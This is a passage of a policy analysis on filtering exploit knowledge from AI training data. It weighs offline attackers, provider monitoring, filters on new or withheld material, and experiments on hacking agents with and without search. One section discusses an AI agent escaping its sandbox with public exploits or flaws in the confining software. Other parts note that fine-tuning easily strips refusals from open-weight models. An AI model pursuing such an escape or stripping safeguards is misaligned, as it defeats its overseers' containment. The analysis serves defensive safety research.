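A model can use the knowledge in its weights without an internet connection, and its user leaves no search history. This might matter to an attacker who uses an employer's network or fears that the police will ask a search company for his records. The advantage is greatest when he runs an open-weight model on his own computer.

Refusals are also a weak safeguard for open-weight models. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* explains that training a model to refuse leaves the unsafe knowledge in its weights, and that bad actors can easily remove the refusals by fine-tuning. A model that never learned the material is unlikely to help much even if it doesn't refuse. In biology, at least, such models still lacked the knowledge after substantial fine-tuning.

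An attacker can prepare to work offline, however. Metasploit and its modules run on his own machine, and he can save a folder of tutorials for the model to search locally. Downloading these once is unlikely to attract attention, because penetration testers and students do it all the time. He also needs a connection eventually if the target is a server on the internet. The offline argument is therefore weak for packaged exploits. It is stronger for troubleshooting, when an attack fails for a reason he didn't expect and the saved tutorials don't cover.

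### Giving the provider something to see

When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can check requests and refuse some. Fable 5 sends cybersecurity queries to the less capable Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 is allowed to look for flaws in source code but not to generate exploits. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, says Anthropic plans to use information it gathers to improve how it handles malicious activity.

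Filtering could give the company another point at which to act. An unfiltered model may answer from memory, so the company has only the conversation to judge by. A filtered model that lacks the answer has to fetch a page, and the company can record the fetch or block the page. For example, a request for help with a program that handles long file names looks innocent, but less so if the model then opens the exploit for CVE-1900-2041. The company could also reserve such pages for approved users.

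The company could already see the question and the answer, though, so the fetch only adds a somewhat clearer signal. That signal is still ambiguous, because the administrator of a ParcelGate server has good reasons to open the same page. The attacker can also avoid the fetch by finding the exploit himself and pasting in the relevant part without its name. The argument also doesn't apply to open-weight models, because no company monitors their use. It therefore supports filtering where a provider controls the model's access to the web, while the offline argument supports it where nobody does.

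### A model cut off from the internet

Ben Moshe's concern about misalignment is most persuasive when developers have isolated the model. Suppose a company runs an AI agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment with no internet connection, and the agent tries to get out. It may need an exploit to escape, but it can't look one up until it is online. It has only what it learned in training, what it can work out, and whatever the sandbox contains. Filtering exploits from its training data could therefore prevent the escape, even if the same agent would find everything it needed within minutes once online.

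The sandbox may contain quite a lot, because developers give agents the source code, manuals and programming tools they need for ordinary work. An agent that can read the code of the software confining it could look for a new flaw, as Mythos did in other software. Another commenter on the post worried that attention to filtering would distract people from an AI smart enough to learn hacking from scratch. Ben Moshe sympathised and said that was why he had opened with a list of risks his proposal did not address.

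General ability made Opus 5 almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but not nearly as good at exploiting them. If the same holds for an agent that has never read about exploitation, it might find a hole in its sandbox and still be unable to use it. The Opus 5 results can't confirm this, because Anthropic held back special training on attacks, but the model may still have read about them.

How much a filter adds also depends on the sandbox. In a comment on another post, Ben Moshe argued that it is feasible to build a sandbox with mathematically provable security and very limited channels in and out. Attack knowledge would be of little use to a model inside it. But an ordinary sandbox runs on ordinary software, some of it old and unpatched. Public exploits for that software may let a model escape, and a filter could have removed those published before the model's knowledge cutoff.

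## The case for filtering only new or unpublished techniques

According to the third position, the critic is right about Metasploit but wrong about material that nobody can download. Neither an attacker nor a filtered model with a search tool can look up a secret technique, because there is no page to fetch. For attacks that depend on the technique, *F* therefore stays close to *S*, and the filter prevents nearly all the help an unfiltered model would have given. On this view, a developer should filter only information that has no substitute, and leave public material in the training data for the benefit of programmers and defenders.

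Nobody seems to have argued this at length for exploits, so this version is a reconstruction. The closest published proposal comes from biology. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls on "newly created (rather than preexisting)" data about pathogens. It sorts biological data into five levels, the lowest of which covers the vast majority of the data and carries no restrictions. The highest level covers data on changes that make potentially pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity. At the top two levels, researchers would run their programs in a secure computing environment, and only checked results could leave it.

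Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for the security nonprofit NTI, argues that such controls should focus on new data, because most of the data needed to train future biological models doesn't exist yet. She considers redacting already public data "likely to be futile" and says it could harm research and public health.

Some experimental evidence supports her. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model did poorly on tasks about human viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then fine-tuned it on viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting both viral sequences it had not seen and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Leaving out public data had weakened the model on these tasks, but people who had the data could at least partly reverse that. Axios' *AI's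 big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) warns that the same could happen with any data that remains on the web.

The argument is weaker for exploits for two reasons. Bloomfield and colleagues rely partly on biological data being expensive and difficult to produce, whereas thousands of people write exploits, and models increasingly do too. Their proposal also controls access to data before AI developers can get it, which makes it closer to a rule about publication than to a training filter.

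US export law also distinguishes between published and unpublished hacking knowledge. According to *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) from BIS, the bureau that administers export controls, the rules don't cover publicly available technology for developing intrusion software, but may cover the same information if it is unpublished. There are exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. The rule doesn't generally control finished exploits, even unpublished ones, though military exploits may fall under other rules. It is a precedent for treating publication as important, but it provides no evidence about training data.

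A filter can also be narrow without considering novelty. *BioTIER* (2026) proposes excluding a tiny set of biological topics from training because their misuse could be catastrophic. For exploits, filtering by potential harm can give different results from filtering by novelty. Return-oriented programming is old but still useful to attackers, while a newly discovered flaw in a program that nobody runs is almost harmless.

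### Four meanings of "new"

Suppose a developer collects training data on day 90 of the ParcelGate timeline. Whether a document counts as new depends on the definition:

| Meaning of "new" | ParcelGate document | Who can get it without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished anywhere | The exploit that the researcher attached to her private report on day 3 | The researcher and the vendor |
| Published but hard to find | Slides in Portuguese from a small workshop on day 50, explaining her exploit | People who attended or know whom to ask |
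| Published after a given date, here day 70 | The Metasploit module from day 75 | Anyone with a browser |
| New combination of known parts | A popular blog post from day 65 that joins the public exploit to an old method of stealing passwords | Anyone who reads the post or has the same idea |

Each definition picks out a different document, and the argument about substitutes applies fully only to the private report.

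It applies partly to the slides. A search engine may never show them to an attacker, but a model that had learned them could explain them in the attacker's own language. BIS's *§ 734.7 Published*, which gives the legal definition of "published", includes information that anyone can buy by subscription or read in an open library, as well as material distributed without limit at a conference. A developer using that definition would keep the slides in the training data, even if an attacker had no practical way of finding them.

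The argument doesn't apply to the Metasploit module, which is recent but trivial to download. Someone who wants to filter recent material needs another reason, such as giving companies time to patch. The blog post is harder to deal with because, as with other scattered pieces, the developer would also have to delete the parts, which would turn the proposal back into a broad filter.

### A web crawl contains almost nothing unpublished

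Most pretraining text is collected by web crawlers, programs that download public pages in bulk. The pages they download are already published, with rare exceptions such as accidental leaks. A filter limited to unpublished techniques would therefore remove almost nothing from this text.

A developer could get unpublished material elsewhere, by licensing a security firm's reports or a vendor's private bug records, or by producing the material itself. Anthropic, for example, keeps a public dashboard of vulnerabilities that its models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it listed 37,966 candidate findings, of which Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, who had patched 629. Some of the remaining candidates will be false alarms, but outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 they had reviewed. A developer in this position could train its next model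 on thousands of flaws that no attacker can look up. A rule against doing so seems clearly worthwhile, and it would not deprive the public of anything.

Text written by models is harder to classify. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) collected public exploits and discarded any that were very short, targeted only Windows or had no CVE. It used a language model to separate code from commentary and packaged the results in a standard format. Nobody had published those exact files, but the attacks in them were public. The novelty-only rule would presumably keep them, even though clean, labelled examples may teach a model more than the originals do.

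Many developers train models by letting them attempt a task repeatedly and rewarding success. If the task is to break into a test server, the model may discover a technique that nobody has written down. A text filter can't prevent this because the task may contain no document to remove. The developer would have to leave out the task itself, as Anthropic did when it withheld cyber-focused training from Opus 5.

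The proposal therefore mainly concerns what a developer adds to the collection people usually mean when they discuss pretraining filters, rather than the collection itself.

### How would a filter recognise something new?

A classifier judges a document by its contents. *RedSage* (2026), for instance, describes one that picked cybersecurity pages out of a large web collection. After the researchers mixed in general text and removed near-duplicates, about 52 million documents remained. But whether a document is new depends on what else exists. If someone posts the ParcelGate exploit on day 60 and someone else reposts it unchanged two years later, a classifier that reads only the text will give both copies the same score.

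The filter therefore needs dates, which are often missing or misleading. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They could date the disclosure for 98%, but the first public exploit for only 36% and a patch for 15.7%. CVE records link to web pages without giving their dates. Catalogues also add old entries in batches. One listed 287 vulnerabilities on its first day, so that date is poor evidence of when they were first exploited.

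A CVE's date is a poor substitute for the exploit's date, because an exploit can appear long after the CVE or before it. Among 1,337 vulnerabilities where the first recorded public exploit came after disclosure, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median gap of 610 days. Some exploits probably appeared earlier than the records show, but an old CVE number doesn't guarantee an old exploit. In the other direction, *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) criticises researchers who assume that a model can't have seen a vulnerability if its CVE appeared after the training cutoff. Attackers may have used a zero-day, and somebody may have written about it, before the CVE record existed.

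It is easier to show that a document is old than that it is new, because one earlier copy in an archived crawl proves it is old, while failing to find a copy proves very little. A cautious developer could treat exploit code as new until it finds an earlier copy, though this would also filter out some old exploits that earlier crawls missed.

Provenance, a record of where a document came from and who has had access to it, works better for private data. Bloomfield and colleagues want scientists to classify their data before collecting it, and want tamper-resistant logs of who later reads or changes it. A security firm could do much the same with its reports. Anthropic's dashboard already publishes a hash of each finding, a fingerprint that lets outsiders check the details later without revealing them now. But the dates beside the hashes come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than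 the date it computed the hash, so outsiders have to trust the company about the dates.

The strictest version of this filter is more practical than it first appears because it mainly covers private sources, whose owners usually know what they haven't published. It covers little of the web, where novelty is hard to establish.

### What happens when it stops being new

The researcher's private exploit may be secret on day 3 and common knowledge by day 75. A model trained without it between those dates will still lack it afterwards, but users lose little if they can look it up. Training on the exploit while it is still secret is harder to correct if the developer then releases the model's weights, because the developer can't recall the copies.

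Developers also reuse filtered data for later models. Suppose a developer removes every exploit in the month it appears and never puts any back. After five years, its collection contains no exploits from that period, even though most of them are no longer new. The developer has then built most of the broad filter it meant to avoid. To prevent this, it has to keep what it removes, record each exploit's date, and decide again before each training run which ones to filter.

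### Holding exploits back for a fixed period

Security researchers already delay publication to give people time to patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team waits 30 more days before publishing technical details. Willis (2021) explained this "90+30" rule, and Willis (2025) still described it as the current policy. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also generally sets a 30-day wait after a patch, for flaws reported from January 2027. The security company VulnCheck quoted an earlier version that set 45 days.

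A developer could apply the same idea to training and leave out exploit material from the last *H* days before it collects its data. It also takes some time, *L*, to get from collecting the data to releasing the model. Without a filter, the newest exploit the model has learned is at least *L* days old on release day. With one, it is at least *L* + *H* days old. If the developer wants *T* days to pass so that people can patch, it needs

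*H* = *T* − *L*

and needs no filter if *L* is already longer than *T*.

Developers rarely give *L* directly, but Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, offer a clue. They tested Anthropic's models on 21 Windows vulnerabilities from January and February 2026, all later than every tested model's knowledge cutoff. The study appeared on 8 June, so by then even the most recent training data was more than four months old. The delay at release may have been shorter, since the models were already in use. Taking *L* as 120 days for illustration gives:

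| Pace of patching | *T* | Filter needed, *H* |
|---|---|---|
| Windows devices on automatic updates, up to the forced restart | 11 days | None |
| Median for known exploited vulnerabilities | 43 days | None |
| Median in the older data from Jacobs and colleagues | 100 days | None |
| Three quarters fixed, in the same older data | 392 days | 272 days |

The first figure comes from Xiao and colleagues, and the second from CyberScoop's description of Verizon's 2026 data breach report. CPO Magazine notes that the report's data ends in October 2025, so it doesn't reflect this year's advances in AI.

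At the median pace, then, the ordinary delay in building a model already allows enough time for patching without a filter. The longer hold of 272 days would help only with systems patched between day 120 and day 392. In the older data, at most a quarter of systems fall in that group, and another quarter would still be vulnerable when the hold ended.

The 43-day median may also make patching look better than it is. CyberScoop reports that the organisations Verizon studied had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, so the median probably covers only the fixes that were completed. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems and medical devices, which may have fixed maintenance schedules or depend on a vendor for updates. A hold of a few months won't protect a device that never gets the patch.

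The starting date matters as well. Willis (2025) describes an "upstream patch gap", in which a component's developers have fixed a flaw but the companies that build products with the component haven't yet passed on the fix. If ParcelGate's flaw were in a shared component, a filtering period that began with the component's fix might end before some customers could install it.

A short hold can also miss most of what it is meant to remove. If data is collected on day 90, a 20-day hold would remove the convenient Metasploit module from day 75 but keep the working exploit from day 60, so the model might still learn the attack. A 60-day hold would remove both, along with the proof of concept.

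Defenders also have reasons to want recent material. Willis (2021) conceded that holding back details makes it harder for them to judge risks, test patches, find related flaws and write rules for detecting attacks. Biologists face a similar difficulty, which *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises for the early days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, and a training filter could make a similar exception for flaws under active attack. This exception matters less for software flaws than for pathogens, because defenders can still read the public page.

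The time-limited filter needs a longer hold if *L* shrinks. A developer that refreshed its model with two-week-old data would need a hold of 29 days to match the 43-day median, and 86 days to match the 100-day median. But the calculation only covers exploits that a model learned in training. Xiao and colleagues' strongest model used the patches to build working exploits for 8 of the 21 Windows flaws, all of which were later than its training data. A model with a search tool can also read an exploit on the day somebody posts it, whatever the values of *L* and *H*.

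## Whether retrieval restores what a filter removed

A model with a search tool can read an exploit it never learned in training, but reading may not be as good as having learned. To measure the difference, a researcher would train two otherwise identical models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and give both the same tasks with and without search. Suppose the unfiltered model completes 40 tasks in a hundred when it has search. The filtered model completes 10 without search and 34 with it. Filtering cost the model 30 tasks, and search restored 24 of them, or 80%. In general, if *F*₀ is the filtered model's score without search, and *F* and *U* are the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models with it,

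share restored = (*F* − *F*₀) / (*U* − *F*₀)

If the share is close to 100%, the filter has almost no effect on a model that can search. O'Brien and colleagues ran a very similar test in biology.

### A biology filter, with the answer supplied

Their models were small compared with commercial ones, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more specialist material. After this training, the unfiltered model scored 50% on the biology part of the WMDP test, where guessing scores 25%.

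O'Brien and colleagues compared two filters. The strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first phase. In the second, it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which let many of them through, so it removed only 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

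The filters removed the knowledge they targeted. When the models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

The fine-tuning attack that these models resisted used 24,453 biology documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained on them twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total. The filtered models resisted far better than models with safeguards added after training, which in earlier work had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, so a determined attacker could run it. O'Brien and colleagues conceded that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

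O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. Experts were supposed to be able to answer the questions unaided, while non-experts would need the abstract. In the closed-book version, the models saw only the question. In the open-book version, they also saw the abstract, and the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. For questions like these, showing a model a relevant passage restores most of what the filter removed.

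A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, did stop models from using the abstracts. But when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with the abstracts, every defence they tested failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

### From answering a question to carrying out an attack

A similar test for exploits would show a model the ParcelGate advisory and ask which kind of input the server mishandles. The model could answer by reading carefully and still be unable to break into anything. To attack a server, it would have to find the advisory itself and write code that works against the target, without four possible commands to choose from, and a single wrong character can make an exploit fail.

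Multiple-choice tests can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. On the original WMDP biology test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used a reduced set of 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models could answer from the choices alone.

For these reasons, the open-book result probably overstates how much retrieval would restore in hacking. However, the models' size and their lack of training in following instructions or using tools are reasons to think it understates the effect, since a current model would get more out of the same page.

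The kind of knowledge also matters. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. The exploit for CVE-1900-2041 is precise knowledge, so a filter can remove it and one page can restore it. Getting a broken exploit to work is more of a skill. If a filter could remove that skill at all, one page probably wouldn't restore it.

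### Stricter filters and larger models

A stricter filter might leave a model less able to use what it retrieves. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. The more effective of their two methods replaced each medical token with a blank marker and trained the model to predict only the remaining text. Token-level filtering can cut one medical sentence from a page about something else and keep the rest of the page.

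They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect of filtering by how much computation an unfiltered model needed to perform equally well. On medical text, the largest token-filtered model only matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. Fine-tuning could still restore the knowledge, but for the largest model it took 13 times as many tokens as it did when a leading method had removed the knowledge after training.

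Filtering may not keep getting more effective with scale in the largest models. Rathi and Radford thought that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few samples a filter misses, or from a few examples supplied by a search tool. If a few search results are enough, filtering could become less effective with scale for models that can search, even if it becomes more effective for models working from memory. They still expected filtering to be useful, because a model that has to reason through an unfamiliar subject in writing gives monitoring systems more text to examine.

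Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, had picked up some basic French from training on English pages that occasionally quoted a little French. Ordinary technical writing similarly contains scraps of attack knowledge, such as a bug report that quotes the command that crashed a server. Even if these scraps don't teach a model to write exploits, they could teach it the vocabulary it needs to search for them.

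### Fifteen vulnerabilities and a search tool

In the best-known hacking experiment with a search tool, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built an agent, a program that lets a model take actions over many steps. The agent needed only 91 lines of code and could use a terminal, browse and search the web, and write and run programs. Fang and colleagues tested it on 15 publicly known vulnerabilities that they had reproduced in an isolated environment.

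With GPT-4 and the CVE descriptions, the agent exploited 13 of the 15, or 87%. This counts a vulnerability as exploited if any of five attempts worked, and a single attempt worked 40% of the time. Without the descriptions, the agent exploited one, or 7%.

Eleven of the vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, and the agent exploited nine of them. The cutoff acted as an almost perfect filter on exploit code for those eleven. The agent exploited all four of the older vulnerabilities, but its two failures on the newer ones had little to do with memory. It had difficulty navigating one website, and the detailed description of the other flaw was in Chinese. Lacking memory of specific exploits therefore seems to have made very little difference to GPT-4's success when it had a description of the flaw and a search tool.

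Fang and colleagues presented the result as evidence that GPT-4 could exploit vulnerabilities on its own. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) objected that the agent could have found the exploits with its search tool. He found public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities, and each flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database linked to its exploit. Most of the exploits were only a few lines long. He also gave GPT-4 only a CVE description, and it failed because the description left out a detail that the public proofs of concept include. Fang and colleagues had not released their prompts or the agent's outputs, so Rohlf could not check which pages the agent had used.

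The list in Rohlf's reply includes a possible counterexample. He marks the flaw in a program called Peering Manager as having no public exploit, yet it is one of the 13 the agent exploited. An advisory may have explained the attack, or Rohlf may have missed an exploit. But if no public exploit existed, the agent worked out at least part of the attack itself.

The disagreement matters less for a narrow filter than for a broad one:

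| What the filter does | If GPT-4 worked out the attacks from the descriptions | If GPT-4 found the attacks on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Removes exploits for particular flaws, and the model has search | Little effect | Little effect |
| Removes the same exploits, and the model has no search | Little effect, if the attacker supplies the description | Large effect, unless the attacker supplies the exploit |
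| Removes general attack techniques too | Possibly a large effect | Depends on how much skill the public exploits require |

On either reading, removing exploits for particular flaws achieves little against a model with search. The experiment can't answer the question in the last row, because GPT-4 had presumably learned a good deal about attacks from older material. A model that had never read about code injection might not know how to use the same page.

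Search was not enough by itself. Fang and colleagues put nine other models, including GPT-3.5, into the same agent framework, and none exploited any of the vulnerabilities, even with the descriptions. They observed that these models were much worse at using tools. Tool use is a general skill, so an exploit filter would leave it largely intact, and it is among the skills that have improved most since 2024.

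Rohlf's objection also explains less of what models can do today. Heelan, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, describes agents that built exploits for a flaw with no public exploit, and *ExploitGym* reports that Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of its test cases. For models like these, a search tool may only save time on flaws they could have exploited without it.

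### How much a description helps

Some of the same researchers later built a harder test. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, collected 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications and tested three agents that ran on GPT-4o. The best results over five attempts were 13% without the CVE descriptions and 25% with them. (The paper's introduction gives 13% as the result with descriptions, but its results and conclusion both give 25%.)

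A description therefore roughly doubled the best score here, whereas in the earlier experiment it raised the score from 7% to 87%. One likely reason is that the earlier exploits were simple, while a person needed 5 to 24 hours to set up and reproduce a single attack for CVE-Bench. The descriptions are also brief, so an agent still has to find the right part of the application and try several approaches.

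One of the three agents, AutoGPT, did better over five attempts without the descriptions. It sometimes found a flaw that was easier to exploit than the one described. A published description can therefore distract a model that is able to recognise easier targets. A later agent, *PenForge* (2026), exploited 12 of the 40 applications without descriptions, more than the original agents did with them.

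CVE-Bench shows how much a pointer helps a model that already knows about web attacks, but not how much a complete exploit would help it, or how much either would help a model without that background.

### Giving hacking agents a library

Other researchers have given agents a library of attack material to search. In the biology test, the passage always contained the answer. A library of old attacks is usually harder to use, because the model has to work out how an existing solution applies to a new problem.

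Shao, Xi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CRAKEN* on 200 challenges from hacking competitions, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Their main library held 1,298 write-ups explaining how people solved earlier challenges. They left out write-ups from the competition that supplied the test, so the agent could learn useful methods but could not look up the solutions.

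The results were mixed:

| Model | Solved without the library | Solved with the library |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.5% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best result, solving 22% of the challenges with a version that also searched a map of how the ideas in the write-ups were related. It solved six more of the 200 challenges than without a library. Because the differences were so small and two models did worse, the experiment is weak evidence that the library helped.

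The kind of material seems to matter. When Shao and colleagues replaced the write-ups with 135 short attack scripts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 16%, fewer than with no library. It solved 17.5% with 4,656 samples of general code, and only 15.5% with all three libraries. Write-ups of how someone solved a problem were more useful than finished code for a different problem, so an exploit filter aimed only at code would miss the more useful material.

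The gain of two or three points doesn't show how much retrieval would restore to a filtered model, because none of the five models was filtered. They had probably already learned much of what the write-ups contain, which would limit what they gained from retrieval. A model that had never seen such material might gain much more from the library, or might be unable to follow it.

*xOffense* (2025) offers some evidence for the second possibility. It compares an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model with a copy fine-tuned for penetration testing, both using the same library. On a practice system called WestWild, the fine-tuned copy completed the whole attack, while the ordinary model scored 0.25 out of 1. Across the six systems tested, the fine-tuned copy gained more from the library. The paper concludes that retrieved information alone was not enough for consistent success.

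This is a little like comparing an unfiltered model with a filtered one, since one model had more training on attacks and both could look things up. If the same pattern holds for filtering, *F* would stay well below *U*. But the ordinary model had not been filtered, and fine-tuning may have improved the other model's ability to format commands and follow a plan, as well as adding facts about hacking. Six practice systems are also a small sample.

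A larger test points to the value of verified material. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) ran two hacking agents on 70 vulnerable systems. Without a library of verified attack knowledge, the agents succeeded on between 44.3% and 61.4% of the systems, depending on the agent and model. They often failed late in an attack, for example when calculating a position in the target's memory. The paper calls the library critical for overcoming these problems, even though one of the models was Gemini 3 Pro, which is already capable at programming.

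### Finding the right page

Search works best for someone who already knows what to ask for. If an attacker gives a filtered model "CVE-1900-2041", the model can find the exploit easily. If he gives it only the address of a login page, the model has to identify the software as ParcelGate, find the version number and search for flaws in that version.

Fang and colleagues describe removing only the CVE description, so the agent presumably still had its search tool when it exploited just one of 15 vulnerabilities. It identified the right flaw in a third of the cases but exploited only one of those. Perhaps it recognised the type of flaw without learning its CVE number, and so never had a good search term. On Rohlf's reading, the description was valuable mainly as a source of search terms.

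A small experiment by Rathi and Radford suggests how filtering could make this harder. They trained a simple classifier on their models' internal activity. With filtered models, the classifier could tell medical text from other text almost as well as with unfiltered ones, but it had more trouble telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A model with no training on attacks might likewise recognise that a task involved hacking but confuse one kind of flaw with another, and open the wrong tutorial. The evidence is weak because the models were small and the experiment did not test their ability to search.

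Agents also don't always search when they should. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) examined six hacking agents with access to libraries and found that the agents rarely consulted the libraries on their own. Whether they did depended heavily on the prompt and on how the developer had described the search tool. An attacker can fix this by adding a sentence telling the model to look things up, so the failure to search would protect mainly against people who don't know to do that.

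A model that relies on memory can also make mistakes. In the tests in *APT-Agent* (2026), an agent tried to run 53 Metasploit modules, 16 of which the model had invented. A correction step fixed 10 of those 16 attempts. Looking up module names avoids this problem, so a filtered model that always looks them up could sometimes do better than an unfiltered one that relies on memory.

### Judging and adapting what it finds

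A model that finds several pages has to decide which one to use. An exploit may be for the wrong version of ParcelGate, or may only crash the server. The agent in *CRAKEN* checked in separate steps whether a document was relevant, whether the advice drawn from it matched the document, and whether the advice answered the question. If a check failed, the agent rewrote its query and tried again. When a smaller model did the retrieval for the main one, the agent solved 19% of the challenges, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no library. Whether a library is useful can evidently depend on how well the model makes these judgements.

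Background knowledge probably helps with such judgements. A model trained on hundreds of exploits may detect that a script lacks a necessary step without running it, whereas a model trained on filtered data would have to run it.

Even a genuine exploit for the right program often needs work before it will run. *Shell or Nothing* (2025) describes a system for automatically packaging public exploits, each with the software it needs and a manual for an agent to follow. The system produced a complete package for 63.5% of 1,825 code collections. In a smaller test on well-supported vulnerabilities, 63.3% of the exploits worked. Leaving out the setup steps, command settings or usage examples could reduce success significantly, and only 3.33% worked without the right base software.

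Filling such gaps mostly takes ordinary programming skill, which an exploit filter doesn't remove. A filter would make more difference where the missing step requires knowledge of exploitation, such as changing an attack to get around a defence it wasn't written for.

The model can also retry. In biology, a mistake may take days to show up in a laboratory, but an attacker with his own copy of ParcelGate can often tell within minutes whether an exploit has worked. Suppose an unfiltered model has a 90% chance at each of three steps, which are finding the right page, judging it correctly and adapting it. It succeeds on 73% of attempts. If filtering lowers each chance to 80%, the model succeeds on only 51%. But with five independent attempts, the unfiltered model succeeds at least once 99.9% of the time and the filtered one 97%, so retries reduce the gap from 22 percentage points to about 3.

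A model that doesn't understand a retrieved page is likely to misread it the same way next time, so real attempts are not independent. The filtered model would then keep failing on the same flaws however often it tried. Researchers could test this by giving filtered and unfiltered models the same search tool and many attempts at each flaw, then checking whether the filtered model catches up or stops improving.

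## Whether models can build exploits that nobody published

If a model can write an exploit itself, it may not matter whether it learned a published one in training. Often it can start from the patch. In patch diffing, an attacker compares a program before and after an update to work out what flaw the vendor fixed. Anyone with a copy of ParcelGate could have done this on day 40, when the vendor released its patch. The first working exploit appeared on the web on day 60. An attacker whose model could write one in a day would not have needed to wait for it, so filtering the published exploit out of that model's training data would not have slowed the attacker down.

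Patch diffing used to be slow work for specialists. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 disclosed vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. In their June 2026 study, they measured how quickly Anthropic's models could turn patches into exploits.

### From a patch to an exploit

The first test used 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code in web pages. Each model worked on an isolated machine with a command line and a text editor but no internet access. It received the public code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. Xiao and colleagues withheld the advisory and the example that the flaw's reporter had sent to Mozilla. They also removed the test that Mozilla's programmers had added with the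 fix, since it might have revealed how to trigger the flaw.

The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Each flaw could let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. Microsoft does not publish the kernel's source code, so the models had to work from compiled programs and an automatic reconstruction of the code. They also had a list of the changed functions and, unlike in the Firefox test, Microsoft's short public advisory. They had no network access. All 21 flaws came after every tested model's knowledge cutoff.

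Each model had three attempts at each flaw. Xiao and colleagues checked the results by running them. A Firefox proof of concept, for example, had to crash the old version but not the patched one. Claude Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and Opus 4.8 came second:

| Result | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, proof of concept (18 flaws) | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox, working exploit (18 flaws) | 8 | 2 |
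| Windows, proof of concept (21 flaws) | 18 | 15 |
| Windows, working exploit (21 flaws) | 8 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox proof of concept in about 12 minutes and its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. Its eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in usage fees, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 came close to a Windows exploit several times but could not join the parts into a complete attack. Opus 4.5, an earlier model, produced only two of the Firefox proofs of concept.

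Anthropic designed the tests and graded its own models. It switched off their safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. The Windows test is better evidence that the models had not seen the exploits before, because Xiao and colleagues say the Windows flaws came after every model's cutoff but don't claim this for the Firefox flaws. Neither test involved a complete attack. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, and the Windows flaws are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine.

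Mythos Preview also failed to exploit 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, and a published exploit might have helped it with those. Suppose an unfiltered model remembers a working exploit for a share *r* of flaws and can build one itself for a share *d*, and that the two are independent. Without search, filtering out the remembered exploits lowers its success rate from *d* + *r*(1 − *d*) to *d*, a loss of

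*r*(1 − *d*)

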